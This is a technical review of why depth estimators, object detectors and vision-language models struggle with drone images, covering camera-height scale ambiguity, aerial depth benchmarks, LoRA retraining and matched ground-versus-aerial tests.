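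Neither method estimates camera height, because the image positions y = fY / Z and h = fH / Z depend only on ratios of lengths. Dividing the camera height, the distances and the sizes of all objects by 25 leaves every pixel where it was. A street seen from 40 m and a perfect 1:25 model of it seen from 1.6 m give the same picture, apart from effects that depend on real distances, such as haze and focus blur.

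Knowing one length resolves the ambiguity. If the model recognises the 17-pixel figure as a person about 1.7 m tall, the camera height is Y = H × y / h = 1.7 × 400 / 17 = 40 m. A one-pixel error in measuring the figure changes this only to 42.5 or 37.8 m. Zhu and colleagues estimated camera heights this way from people and cars. A lane of standard width would also work.

The height can also come from outside the picture. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, take it from a car's factory calibration, along with the pitch, to calculate how large an object should look at each place on the road. With θ for the downward tilt and v for the number of pixels below the centre of the picture, their formula for the distance of the ground becomes

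Z = fY / (v cos θ + f sin θ).

For a level camera this is fY / v, and for a camera pointing straight down it is Y. Because Y multiplies the whole expression, a height that is wrong by a factor of 25 makes every distance wrong by the same factor at any tilt. With the drone at 40 m and a correctly estimated pitch of -45 degrees, the ground at the centre of the picture is 57 m away, but the rule that assumes a height of 1.6 m gives 2.3 m.

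### A known height helps only a network that has seen others

Giving a network the camera's height and tilt isn't enough if it never learned how they relate to distance. Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020), in *Camera Pose Matters*, tested this indoors with InteriorNet, which contains computer-generated rooms, and ScanNet, which contains real ones. They trained some networks only on views within 5 degrees of level from heights of 1.45 to 1.55 m, and others on each dataset's natural mix of views. They gave some of the networks the camera's pose (its height, pitch and roll) as a map of the distance to the floor or ceiling of an empty room at each pixel. The table gives the average error as a share of the true distance.

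| Training views | Test views | Pose supplied? | InteriorNet | ScanNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, about 1.5 m | Level, about 1.5 m | No | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Level, about 1.5 m | Natural mix | No | 26.5% | 31.7% |
| Level, about 1.5 m | Natural mix | Yes | 26.4% | 30.1% |
| Natural mix | Evenly spread poses | No | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| Natural mix | Evenly spread poses | Yes | 10.6% | 15.4% |

Networks trained on level views did much worse on the natural mix. Camera height and angle changed together in this test, and changing the angle also changes what is in view, so an expected height explains only some unknown part of the drop in performance. Supplying the pose hardly helped these networks, because the pose map had been almost the same for every training picture and they had little chance to learn how distance depends on it. It helped networks trained on varied views much more, reducing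 their error on InteriorNet by 42 percent.

With varied training, supplying an inexact pose still helped on InteriorNet when the height was off by less than 0.3 m or the pitch by less than 5 degrees. Zhao and colleagues also rotated the training pictures as if the camera had turned, and recalculated the distances to match. This reduced the errors of the networks trained on level views to 23.7 and 28.3 percent. They did not simulate moving the camera up or down, because that exposes surfaces the original picture doesn't show.

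### What is left when the camera points straight down

In a nadir view over flat ground, every distance equals the camera height. A network given the camera's pose therefore has almost nothing left to estimate, but without the pose it has lost its main cue.

An object's known size can still be used to estimate distance in an aerial view. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 4.5 m long that covers 112 pixels must be about 40 m below the camera. If the car is really 5 m long, the true height is about 45 m, so an error in the assumed size causes a proportional error in the distance. People are less useful from above because their standing height is hard to see.

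Another cue is the outward lean of tall objects, which gives their height as a fraction of the camera's. In the earlier example, the person's feet are 268 pixels from the centre and the head is 280, so the person's height is 1 - 268/280, or about 4 percent, of the camera's. This is again a ratio, and converting it to metres requires the height of either the person or the drone. Occlusion shows which of two things is nearer, but not by how much.

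The lean does show where straight down is, because vertical edges all point away from that spot. Single-image calibration could in principle use this lean to recognise a nadir view. Jin and colleagues included views straight up and straight down in training, but their tests on whole scenes went no steeper than -50 degrees. Veicht and colleagues trained on pitches between -45 and 45 degrees, so a nadir view is well outside their network's training range.

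### Do newer models use the same cues?

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven vision-language models which of two objects was closer to the camera. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They rendered scenes in which the nearer object was smaller, or higher in the frame, than the farther one. They also looked for such cases in photographs of rooms where a depth sensor had recorded the distances.

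| Model and pictures | Both cues right | Size misleading | Position misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rendered | 94.4% | 50.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 89.2% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, rendered | 98.6% | 42.0% | 7.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, photographs | 86.2% | 53.1% | 46.5% |

Unlike MonoDepth, these models used size as well as position, though position affected their estimates more in eight of the eleven. Position was also the more reliable cue in the photographs. The lower object was nearer in 76 percent of pairs that clearly differed in vertical position, while the larger object was nearer in 58 percent of pairs that clearly differed in size.

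The models' internal features contained better information about distance than their answers reflected. Zou and Marttinen trained a simple classifier to pick the nearer object from Qwen's internal features, and it was right 99 percent of the time in rendered scenes where position was misleading. Strengthening that signal inside the model raised the accuracy of its answers from 42.8 to 71.4 percent. On photographs, the same change added about 6 points for Qwen but lowered the accuracy of both Gemma models they tested.

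For drone pictures, assuming that "lower in the frame means nearer" is a less serious fault than assuming a fixed camera height, because over flat ground it fails only when the camera points straight down. Questions about which object is nearer wouldn't reveal a fixed-height assumption. *DepthCues* (2024) tests large pretrained vision models on six cues, including size and height in the frame, but a model can recognise a cue without using it to estimate distance. None of these studies settles whether current models that learned from web photographs assume a standing person's camera height. Testing that would require pictures of the same scene from several heights, with answers in metres.

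## How large are depth errors in drone images, and does retraining remove them?

Models that estimate distances well in rooms and streets can estimate that ground 185 m away is only 2 m away in a drone image. Most of this error is in scale. The better models get the proportions of a scene almost right but the distances in metres wrong. Retraining on drone images corrects much of the error in cities and less of it over farmland, and it can make a model less accurate at ground level.

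Researchers usually report two numbers. The absolute relative error is the average over all pixels of

|estimated depth − true depth| / true depth.

If a model estimates that a point 100 m away is at 70 m, the error is 30 percent. An estimate that is too small can't have an error above 100 percent, because the smallest possible estimate is zero. An average error just below 100 percent therefore usually means nearly all the estimates are close to zero.

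The other number, δ₁, is the share of pixels whose estimate is within about 25 percent of the true depth. More exactly, a pixel passes if

max(estimated / true, true / estimated) < 1.25.

For a point 100 m away, estimates between 80 and 125 m pass. Estimates of 79 m and 2 m both fail, so a low share of passing estimates doesn't show how large the errors are.

### Four sets of drone pictures

Song and colleagues assembled their benchmark, AerialMetric, from four parts.

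| Part | Pictures | Origin | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique | 47,000 | Survey flights over 25 sites, 30 to 180 m up | Training and testing |
| Decoupled | 4,600 | Controlled flights over four sites, 80 and 120 m up | Testing |
| Synthetic | 16,000 | Google Earth Studio and a game engine | Training |
| Wild | 1,100 | Drone videos from the internet | Testing |

The true depths in the Oblique part come from laser scanners or from 3D models built from many overlapping photographs. Its 1,400 test pictures show regions of the 25 sites that were set aside for testing, and the team removed training pictures taken within a 50 m strip around each region. But a drone 120 m up with its camera pitched 45 degrees down photographs ground 120 m ahead, so some training pictures may still show ground from the test regions.

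The controlled flights covered a building, a lawn, farmland and a factory. At each site the drone flew 16 routes, one for every combination of four pitches, two heights and two cameras. Satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres kept the other settings constant when one setting changed.

Internet videos don't include distances, so Song and colleagues reconstructed each scene's shape from the video and set its scale using landmarks, vehicles or lane markings of known size. When they tested the method on survey pictures with known depths, the average error was 1.19 percent.

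### The same models on the ground and in the air

The table gives the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within 25 percent of the true depth, for four models that Song and colleagues tested zero-shot and without supplying the focal length. The ground-level average covers seven standard datasets, including NYUv2 (rooms) and KITTI (streets).

| Model | NYUv2 (rooms) | KITTI (streets) | Ground-level average | Oblique drone pictures, city | Controlled flights, factory |
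|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 91.9% | 85.4% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DepthPro | 91.9% | 38.3% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniDepthV2 | 93.4% | 91.4% | 74.8% | 34.1% | 46.7% |
| MoGe2 | 96.7% | 64.7% | 76.8% | 5.1% | 34.8% |

Ground-level results vary a lot too. ZoeDepth, which was trained to predict depth in metres on NYUv2 and KITTI, scored only 3.2 percent on HAMMER, another ground-level collection. Still, both ZoeDepth and DepthPro scored 0.0 percent on every type of scene in the Oblique and Decoupled parts.

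The size of the errors differs widely between models, which the shares don't show. In one city picture, two marked points were 185 and 219 m from the camera. ZoeDepth placed them at 2.0 and 2.3 m and DepthPro at 1.7 and 2.1 m, roughly a hundred times too near. MoGe2 placed them at 118 and 143 m, about two thirds of the true distances. Most of MoGe2's pixels in city pictures also fail the test, but its average error was 48 percent, compared with 97 percent for ZoeDepth.

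All the models estimated the ratio of the two points' distances nearly correctly. The farther point was actually 1.19 times as far away as the nearer one, and the estimates were 1.15 for ZoeDepth and 1.21 for MoGe2.

### Mostly a matter of scale

*OrthoTrack* (Dhaouadi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the depth error a single change of scale would remove. Its MovingDrone videos are rendered from a detailed 3D model of Berlin, so the depth of every pixel is known exactly. The cameras fly between 26 and 1,145 m above the ground and point on average 44 degrees from straight down.

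They scored each model on ten test videos, first using its original depth maps and then after multiplying each map by the single number that brought it closest to the true depths.

| Model | Average error | Average error, rescaled | Within 25% | Within 25%, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe2 | 30% | 1.4% | 35.3% | 100.0% |
| UniDepthV2 | 39% | 2.9% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| Metric3D v2 | 90% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
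| DepthPro | 99% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| Depth Anything V2, metric version | 94% | 31.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

Rescaling makes the test easier for aerial views than for street views. In a view looking straight down from 120 m, a model that gave every pixel the same depth would pass after rescaling wherever the buildings were lower than 24 m. But in 92 percent of MovingDrone frames the camera is tilted more than 20 degrees from straight down, and Depth Anything V2 failed on most pixels even after rescaling. An easier test alone therefore does not explain the near-perfect scores of MoGe2 and UniDepthV2.

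The result for MoGe2 is the same on real photographs. In a side experiment, Song and colleagues rescaled its depth estimates for a selection of their Oblique pictures. The average error was 3.25 percent, and 99.98 percent of pixels were within the bound.

MoGe2 did better than UniDepthV2 on the rendered views of Berlin but worse on the real city pictures, so neither is consistently better on drone images. MovingDrone contains no people, so a model can't use their familiar size to help set the scale.

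The errors go in both directions. *UAVScenes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot depth estimates with laser measurements over a town, a valley, an airport and an island. Three versions of ZoeDepth had average errors of 89 to 98 percent, and the large version of Depth Anything had an average error of 47 percent. The large version of its successor, Depth Anything V2, averaged 152 percent, which is possible only if many of its estimates were too large.

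It is unclear whether the shares within 25 percent in *UAVScenes* are fractions or percentages, because one is 1.67 and most of the others are below 0.5. The same four sites are also part of AerialMetric's Oblique collection, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

### Height and pitch

The controlled flights show how MoGe2's average error changes with the camera's pitch and height. Each figure averages over the other settings.

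| Site | -90° | -75° | -60° | -45° | 80 m | 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 32.0% | 24.0% | 22.9% | 36.5% | 24.0% | 33.9% |
| Factory | 34.5% | 21.1% | 18.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 31.0% |
| Lawn | 40.6% | 29.8% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| Farmland | 74.0% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% |

At all four sites, the error was lowest at -60 degrees and higher at both ends of the pitch range. If unfamiliar pitch were the whole problem, the error should have been lowest at -45 degrees, the pitch closest to an ordinary photograph's. Song and colleagues attribute the poor results at -90 degrees to the lack of horizon cues, but the horizon is also out of the frame at the other three pitches. A view straight down does remove the vertical-position cue and hide the walls of buildings, and either could contribute to the error.

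The increase in error at -45 degrees may come from distance. When the drone is 120 m up, the ground at the centre of the picture is 120 m away at -90 degrees, 139 m at -60 and 170 m at -45. MoGe2's estimates also got worse when the drone flew higher.

MoGe2's depth estimates evidently reflected part of the change in height but not all of it. If all the estimates for the building were too small, the average error of 24.0 percent at 80 m means that they averaged 76.0 percent of the true depths. At 120 m, they would have averaged 66.1 percent. The true depths grew by half between those heights, so the estimates would have grown by about 31 percent. The same calculation gives 25 to 38 percent for the other sites.

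### The missing focal length

A depth estimate based on an object's known size, Z = fH / h, is proportional to the focal length. For images of equal width, the narrower of the two cameras on the controlled flights has a focal length 1.44 times that of the wider one. A model that used the wide camera's focal length for the narrow camera's images would place everything at 69 percent of its true distance, and that error alone would fail the 25 percent test.

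Song and colleagues therefore also ran some of the models with the true focal length, without retraining them. The table shows how this changed the share of pixels with predicted depth within 25 percent of the true depth.

| Scene | MoGe2 | MoGe2 with focal length | UniDepthV2 | UniDepthV2 with focal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique, city | 5.1% | 18.1% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Building | 26.6% | 59.7% | 35.0% | 43.5% |
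| Factory | 34.8% | 83.4% | 46.7% | 61.0% |
| Lawn | 19.5% | 61.0% | 33.8% | 57.4% |
| Farmland | 0.0% | 0.8% | 57.9% | 91.0% |

On the factory images, giving MoGe2 the focal length without retraining it brought its score close to the 90.2 percent it reached when retrained without the focal length. The focal length also raised MoGe2's score on KITTI's street images from 64.7 to 93.8 percent, so errors from a missing focal length are not specific to drone images.

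But the focal length explains only part of the failure. Providing it helped MoGe2 much less in the city and hardly at all over farmland. Metric3D v2 and Depth Anything 3 both scored at least 96 percent on NYUv2 and KITTI, but even with the focal length they scored at most 0.1 percent on every group of aerial pictures.

When MoGe2 was not given the focal length, its average error was lower with the wide camera at three of the four sites. The two cameras also differ in sensor and resolution, so these flights isolate the effect of field of view less cleanly than the effects of height and pitch.

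### Retraining on drone images

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned MoGe2 on their Oblique and Synthetic pictures, plus a small share of ground-level ones. On oblique city pictures, the share of depth estimates within 25 percent of the true depth rose from 5.1 to 89.3 percent, and the average error fell from 48.4 to 10.3 percent. That is still an error of about 12 m for a point 120 m away.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that limits how much a network can change. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with

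W + (α / r) BA.

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices A and B, and α sets the strength of the change. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, W has about 1.05 million weights, while A and B together have 197,000 at the chosen rank of 96.

The next table compares LoRA with other ways of retraining MoGe2. It gives the average share of pixels with predicted depth within 25 percent of the true depth on three groups of test pictures.

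| What they trained | Oblique | Controlled flights | Ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| All the weights | 95.6% | 86.0% | 56.7% |
| Everything except the image encoder | 87.7% | 82.5% | 35.8% |
| Only the part that outputs the scale | 53.0% | 71.9% | 36.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 82.9% | 84.3% | 80.7% |
| LoRA, rank 96 | 84.4% | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% |

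Full fine-tuning gave the best results on drone pictures but lowered the ground-level score by 20 points, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. LoRA at rank 96 scored 11 points lower than full fine-tuning on the Oblique pictures and 2 points lower on the controlled flights, but its ground-level score was slightly higher than before retraining.

LoRA's restriction on the weights may not be the only reason it preserved more of the original model. Full fine-tuning ran for more than 9,000 steps, while the LoRA runs lasted 1,800 and omitted several of the training penalties. Training for fewer steps could have had this effect by itself. The drop at rank 128 is also hard to explain from a single run.

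Retraining only the part of MoGe2 that outputs the overall scale helped correct the scale error, but far less than LoRA did, and training was unstable. Song and colleagues argue that the frozen encoder distorts the shape of aerial scenes because its built-in assumptions about field of view and perspective are wrong for them. That is hard to reconcile with the 99.98 percent that MoGe2 reached after rescaling. The frozen features may instead describe the shape well enough but contain too little information about how far away the scene is.

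Mixed training data protected some ground-level skills. LoRA kept the average ground-level score at 77.6 percent, about the same as before retraining, even when the training data contained only the Oblique pictures. But the score on ETH3D, one of the seven collections, fell from 88.8 to 61.5 percent. Adding synthetic drone pictures raised it to 71.5 percent, and giving ground-level pictures a 5 percent share of the training examples raised it to 86.7 percent.

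### Where retraining falls short

Farmland remained the hardest of the controlled scenes. Without the true focal length, the retrained MoGe2 had 54.2 percent of pixels within the bound there, compared with 87.6 to 94.0 percent at the other three sites. With the true focal length, the farmland figure rose to 71.2 percent. Song and colleagues suggest that repetitive vegetation and few distinct structures make farmland difficult. A field also contains few objects of known size, so rows of crops seen from 100 m can look much like smaller plants seen from closer up.

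Yet UniDepthV2 scored 91.0 percent zero-shot on the same farmland when given the focal length, so the pictures must contain usable evidence about distance. The team guesses that UniDepthV2's training data included similar land, but doesn't test this.

On natural landscapes in the Oblique part, retraining raised MoGe2's score from 23.0 to 73.6 percent, about the same as UniDepthV2's 73.0 percent without retraining. Fine-tuning UniDepthV2 with LoRA gave smaller gains. Its average rose from 39.1 to 57.8 percent on the Oblique pictures and from 41.6 to 72.3 percent on the controlled flights.

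The internet videos are the hardest test because their places, cameras and flight paths are all uncontrolled. Retraining raised MoGe2's score on them from 9.5 to 53.7 percent and lowered its average error from 55 to 21 percent, but nearly half the pixels were still outside the bound.

### Estimating the camera first

*DAPM* (Ling, Diao and colleagues, 2026) built the camera's position into the network. Its model, also called DAPM, estimates the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view from the picture. It then uses them to calculate the distance to the ground at each pixel, assuming the ground is perfectly flat.

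The conversion begins by rotating the picture to undo the roll. The field of view then gives two angles for each pixel: a, its angle to the side of the camera's viewing axis, and b, its angle above that axis. With φ for the pitch, measured here from straight down, and h for the height, the distance is

d = h √(tan² a + tan²(φ + b) + 1).

At the centre of the picture, a = b = 0, so the formula again gives a distance of 57 m for a drone 40 m up at a pitch of -45 degrees. The term for the sideways angle is exact only when the camera points straight down. At a tilt of 45 degrees and a sideways angle of 25 degrees, the formula underestimates the distance by about 5 percent.

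DAPM uses this map of expected ground depth in two ways. During training, it compares the map for the estimated camera with the map for the true one, so an error in any of the four values shows up across the whole picture. It also passes the map to the branch that estimates the real depths, which uses it only as a hint because real ground has hills and buildings. That branch sorts each pixel's depth into 16 and then 64 intervals before giving a final value, and it decides separately whether a pixel lies beyond the measurable range, as the sky does.

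Ling and colleagues made 42,000 training pictures in CARLA, a driving simulator. They varied the camera's height from 10 to 100 m, its pitch from slightly above level to slightly past straight down, its roll by up to 30 degrees and its field of view from 30 to 120 degrees. This variety gives the network a chance to learn how depth depends on the camera. Networks trained only on level views could not learn this even when Zhao and colleagues supplied the camera's pose.

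DAPM estimated both depth and the camera better than existing methods on this collection. But the collection's 857 validation pictures come from the same simulator as its training pictures. A single picture shows the camera's height only if it contains something of known size, and a simulator builds its towns from a limited stock of cars, people and buildings. A network can learn the sizes of those models, which may help it less in a real town. Real lenses, weather and terrain also vary more than simulated ones, and the collection's pictures all use the simulator's clear-weather setting.

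### What the errors can mean

Assuming a fixed camera height would produce errors about as large as those of the worst models. A rule that assumes 1.6 m would estimate distances at 2.0 percent of their true values for a drone at 80 m and 1.3 percent for a drone at 120 m, giving average relative errors of 98.0 and 98.7 percent. On the controlled flights, DepthPro's errors were 96.7 to 97.8 percent and ZoeDepth's were 95.2 to 96.6 percent. A fixed height would also preserve the proportions of the scene, and DepthPro's proportions were largely correct after rescaling.

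However, a model could also take the proportions from other cues and the scale from distances common in its training pictures, without using any rule about camera height. MoGe2's estimates also don't fit a strictly fixed camera height, because they grew by roughly a third when the drone climbed from 80 to 120 m.

A wrong focal length can explain errors like MoGe2's on the factory, but not ZoeDepth's estimate of 2 m for a distance of 185 m, because confusing the two cameras used on the controlled flights changes distances by a factor of only 1.44.

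The limited range of depths in training is another possible cause, but it would not by itself explain estimates as low as 2 m. NYUv2 contains rooms, and researchers usually ignore anything beyond 80 m in KITTI, so a model that learned metric scale from these two datasets had no examples at 100 m. If it had merely reached its upper limit, it would estimate 80 m. Wang and colleagues tested a version of ZoeDepth that learned metric scale from KITTI alone, and its average error was 97.6 percent at sites where the drone flew about 80 m up. If its estimates were uniformly too small, they averaged about 2 m, which is nearer than most of the road in a KITTI picture. This fits a model that assumes a fixed camera height better than one that defaults to typical street distances, but it is an inference from one average.

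The retraining results don't show which of these explanations is right, because adding drone pictures changed the pitches, heights, distances, fields of view and scenery in the training data all at once. The controlled flights don't settle it either, because they include no eye-level view, and the ground-level scores come from different places and cameras.

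## Do object detectors and vision-language models fail on drone images?

Object detectors and vision-language models both do poorly on drone images, but most of the tests don't show how much of this is due to the viewpoint. Measuring the effect of viewpoint requires testing a model on the same task with images of the same things from the ground and from the air. A low score on aerial images alone could also mean that the questions are hard or that the model is bad at the task from any viewpoint.

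### The same streets from a tripod and from a drone

Dutta, Das and colleagues came closest to a matched test for detectors in *Multiview Aerial Visual Recognition (MAVREC)* (2024). They filmed roads, car parks and a harbour in northern Europe simultaneously from a drone 25 to 45 m up and from a phone or action camera on a tripod. Where the rules banned drones, they filmed the aerial view from the balcony of a tall building. They drew boxes around ten kinds of object in both sets of videos, including cars, people and street lights.

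They then trained separate detectors for each view, using 8,605 frames from each, and tested them on another 1,614. The score is average precision, averaged over the classes and over several thresholds for how tightly a box must fit. Medium objects are between 32 and 96 pixels on a side.

| Detector | Ground | Aerial | Medium objects, ground | Medium objects, aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 20.8% | 23.6% | 24.0% | 44.9% |
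| Deformable DETR | 18.2% | 10.3% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Deformable DETR, pretrained on COCO | 58.6% | 33.2% | 80.2% | 51.0% |
| Yolo-NAS | 41.2% | 27.0% | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| YOLOv7 | 45.0% | 31.9% | 74.4% | 63.1% |

Four of the five detectors that Dutta and colleagues tested scored 8 to 25 points lower on aerial frames than on ground frames. The fifth, DETR, scored slightly higher on the aerial frames, although they write that every detector did better on the ground frames. They attribute the drop to the smaller size of objects seen from the air. Size can't easily explain all of it, because the four detectors also did worse on medium objects (32 to 96 pixels), though the aerial objects in that group may be nearer the lower limit.

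Each aerial version of a detector was trained on aerial frames, so these scores compare ground and aerial images after equal training. They don't measure how well a detector trained only on ground views works on drone images. Some of the paired scenes also differ because the drone hovered behind the tripod and recorded a wider area.

### Ground views in the training data

If pretraining on eye-level photographs taught detectors habits that hurt them on aerial images, it should help less there. Pretraining on COCO raised Deformable DETR's score by 40 points on ground frames and only 23 on aerial ones, but the aerial score started lower, and both scores grew by a factor of 3.2. Either the useful things a detector learns from photographs far outweigh the bad habits, or later training on aerial frames removes those habits.

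Dutta and colleagues also compared different kinds of pretraining. In the table, Deformable DETR always trains on MAVREC's aerial frames last.

| Pretraining | Score on aerial frames |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| VisDrone (drone pictures from China) | 20.9% |
| COCO (ordinary photographs) | 33.2% |
| MAVREC's own ground frames | 44.8% |

Pretraining on ordinary photographs worked better than pretraining on drone images. The reverse would be expected if viewpoint mattered most. But COCO, the set of ordinary photographs, has about 122,000 images and the VisDrone detection set has about 10,000, so the difference in size may explain the result.

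The result for MAVREC's ground frames is harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues conclude that a detector needs to learn the geography, meaning the colours of the landscape, how crowded the streets are and which cars people drive. However, they divided each video into training, validation and test parts, so the training frames show the same streets as the test frames, and perhaps some of the same parked cars. Pretraining on ground frames from a different Scandinavian town would separate the effect of learning about the region from the effect of learning those particular streets.

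Adding ground frames to the aerial ones also helped. About 2,000 of them improved Deformable DETR's low starting score by up to 270 percent, and more made no further difference. YOLOv7 needed as many ground frames as aerial ones to reach its best score.

### Detectors that search for any word

An ordinary detector can find only the classes it was trained on, but an open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever matches a given word or phrase, so people can use it on new kinds of pictures without retraining. Dutta and colleagues ran one, Grounding DINO, on MAVREC's aerial frames. It scored 20.4 percent, about the same as the detector pretrained on VisDrone and less than half the best score.

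Dutta and colleagues take this as evidence that such models are biased towards ground views. But they give no score for Grounding DINO on the matching ground frames, although they had those frames, so the gap remains unmeasured. One of MAVREC's ten classes, "other", is also unfair to a detector that works from words. It contains things that only look like the other classes, such as concrete blocks that resemble cars from above, and nobody could guess that from its name. If they counted this class and Grounding DINO scored zero on it, the model's average over the remaining nine would be 22.7 percent.

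Camera geometry alone gives reason to expect errors from programs that estimate a person's pose. Some of them fit a three-dimensional body to the picture on the assumption that the camera is level. If the camera points 45 degrees down, they show an upright person leaning 45 degrees towards it. The problem is worse when the camera points straight down. The person in the earlier nadir example covered only 12 pixels from feet to head, which leaves very little detail for locating elbows and knees. A program that assumes the top of the picture is up would also show people near the bottom edge upside down. Correcting for the camera angle cannot recover a face or legs that are hidden from view.

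### How far are vision-language models from people?

Four recent benchmarks test VLMs on aerial pictures.

- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialUAV*, set 14 kinds of task on real drone pictures and videos, some of them from MAVREC.
- Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AeroGround*, show a model drone and ground pictures of the same computer-generated scene and ask questions that link the two.
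- Sun, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Think from the Sky?*, ask about nadir views. Their benchmark is called UAVReason.
- Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate UAV Image Perception*, built AerialSense from five existing collections. The model has to locate an object from a description, judge whether a statement is true, or pick one of several answers.

The table gives the best score of any model that got no extra training or help. For UAVReason, another language model judged whether the answers were right.

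| Benchmark | Questions | Guessing | People | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialUAV | 4,331 | 14.4% | 89.0% | GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | 56.7% |
| AeroGround | 2,250 | 24.6% | 93.3% | Doubao-seed-2.0-pro (early 2026) | 54.4% |
| UAVReason, single pictures | 204,777 | – | – | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 35.5% |
| AerialSense, true or false | 53,374 in all three tasks | 50% | – | Qwen2.5-Max (2025) | 77.0% |
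| AerialSense, multiple choice | as above | 25% | – | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 82.9% |
| AerialSense, locating | as above | – | – | Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 17.9% |

These scores all come from models released before mid-2026, and newer models may do much better. On SpatialUAV, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.4 percent, while Qwen3.5-9B, a slightly larger model from a later generation, scored 42.5 percent.

The human scores also call for caution. On SpatialUAV, people answered a random fifth of the questions (863). GPT-5.4 scored 50.2 percent on the same questions, 39 points behind people. It scored 6.5 points higher on the full set, a larger difference than a random sample of that size would normally produce, so the two runs may have differed in some other way. On AeroGround, four colleagues of the researchers reportedly answered all 2,250 questions. But all 11 human task scores are multiples of one thirtieth,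 as we would expect if they had answered 30 questions per task.

The average hides very different results on different tasks. These are some of GPT-5.4's scores on SpatialUAV.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the other drone's view of the same scene | 26.9% | 92.6% | 99.5% |
| Find the marked regions that show a named object | 8.0% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| Say which marked regions are closer or farther | 9.2% | 53.6% | 97.6% |
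| Give the direction of a region as on a clock face | 7.5% | 50.6% | 95.4% |
| Find an object from one drone view in another | 1.4% | 28.8% | 85.6% |
| Estimate the turn and distance between two drone views | 0.9% | 8.2% | 40.2% |

Metric3D, a depth model, produced the answers to the distance questions, and people checked them. Its successor made errors of scale on aerial images, but such errors would matter little here because the answers depend only on the order of the distances.

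The last task was hard for people as well. In one example, the second drone was turned 180 degrees from the first and was 67.5 m away. GPT-5.4 answered 174 degrees and 39 m. An answer counts only if it is within 10 degrees and 10 m, so GPT-5.4 got no credit because its distance was 42 percent too short, even though its direction was almost perfect. A person who answered 75 m got full marks.

Awkward answer formats don't seem to explain the low scores. Zhang and colleagues turned four of the tasks into multiple-choice questions for three models, and the scores changed little and sometimes got worse.

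### Do these scores measure the viewpoint?

None of the four benchmarks includes the same question asked separately about a ground picture and an aerial picture of the same scene. UAVReason and AerialSense have no matched ground pictures. SpatialUAV and AeroGround do, but their paired questions require the model to use both views at once, so a wrong answer could come from misreading the aerial picture, misreading the ground picture or failing to connect them.

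Still, some comparisons within the benchmarks bear on viewpoint, though two from SpatialUAV point in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 chose the matching picture 92.6 percent of the time when both views came from drones and 79.8 percent when one came from the ground, which suggests that changing viewpoint made the task harder. But when it had to list which marked regions appear in both pictures, it scored 32.8 percent on two drone views and 44.2 percent on a drone view paired with a ground view. People scored about 93 percent on both versions of this second task, so the version with a ground view was not obviously easier.

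Yi and colleagues compared questions that start from the aerial view and ask about the ground view with questions that go the other way. The tasks differ in how easy they are to guess, so they used an adjusted accuracy,

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Doubao-seed-2.0-pro's 54.4 percent, with chance at 24.6, becomes 39.5. Averaged over all the models, the adjusted score was 9.6 percent for questions about the ground view and 8.8 for questions about the aerial view. Questions that didn't require carrying information from one view to the other scored 24.7. So connecting the views was hard in both directions, and having to answer in the aerial picture made almost no difference.

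The drone's angle made little difference either. The models averaged 35.3 percent on views from straight above and 35.8 percent on aerial views from a forward-facing camera. Doubao-seed-2.0-pro did better from straight above, with 55.6 percent compared with 49.9. If the models depended on a horizon or on the usual meaning of "higher in the frame", the view from straight above should have been clearly harder. But the two groups may contain different mixtures of questions, and both also included a ground picture that the models could use.

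Accuracy did depend on whether the two cameras faced the same way. With a forward-facing drone camera, it averaged 36.7 percent when the viewing directions differed by less than 45 degrees and 33.1 percent otherwise. Doubao-seed-2.0-pro dropped from 52.4 to 42.4 percent. The difficulty is in mentally rotating a scene, and it would also arise between the views of two people on opposite pavements.

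AeroGround's scenes are simulated, so Yi and colleagues also wrote 300 questions about real drone and ground footage of road junctions. Doubao-seed-2.0-pro scored 45.7 percent on them, compared with 46.8 percent on the same mixture of tasks in the simulation. Across nine models, the two scores differed by 2.6 points on average, so the computer graphics probably did not cause the low scores.

### Does spatial training carry over to drone images?

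Several groups have trained VLMs for spatial reasoning, mostly on indoor scenes and views from human height. Zhang and colleagues tested nine of these models on SpatialUAV and found that the training doesn't reliably transfer to drone views. The best, VST-7B-SFT, scored 29.7 percent. Enlarging the images helped little.

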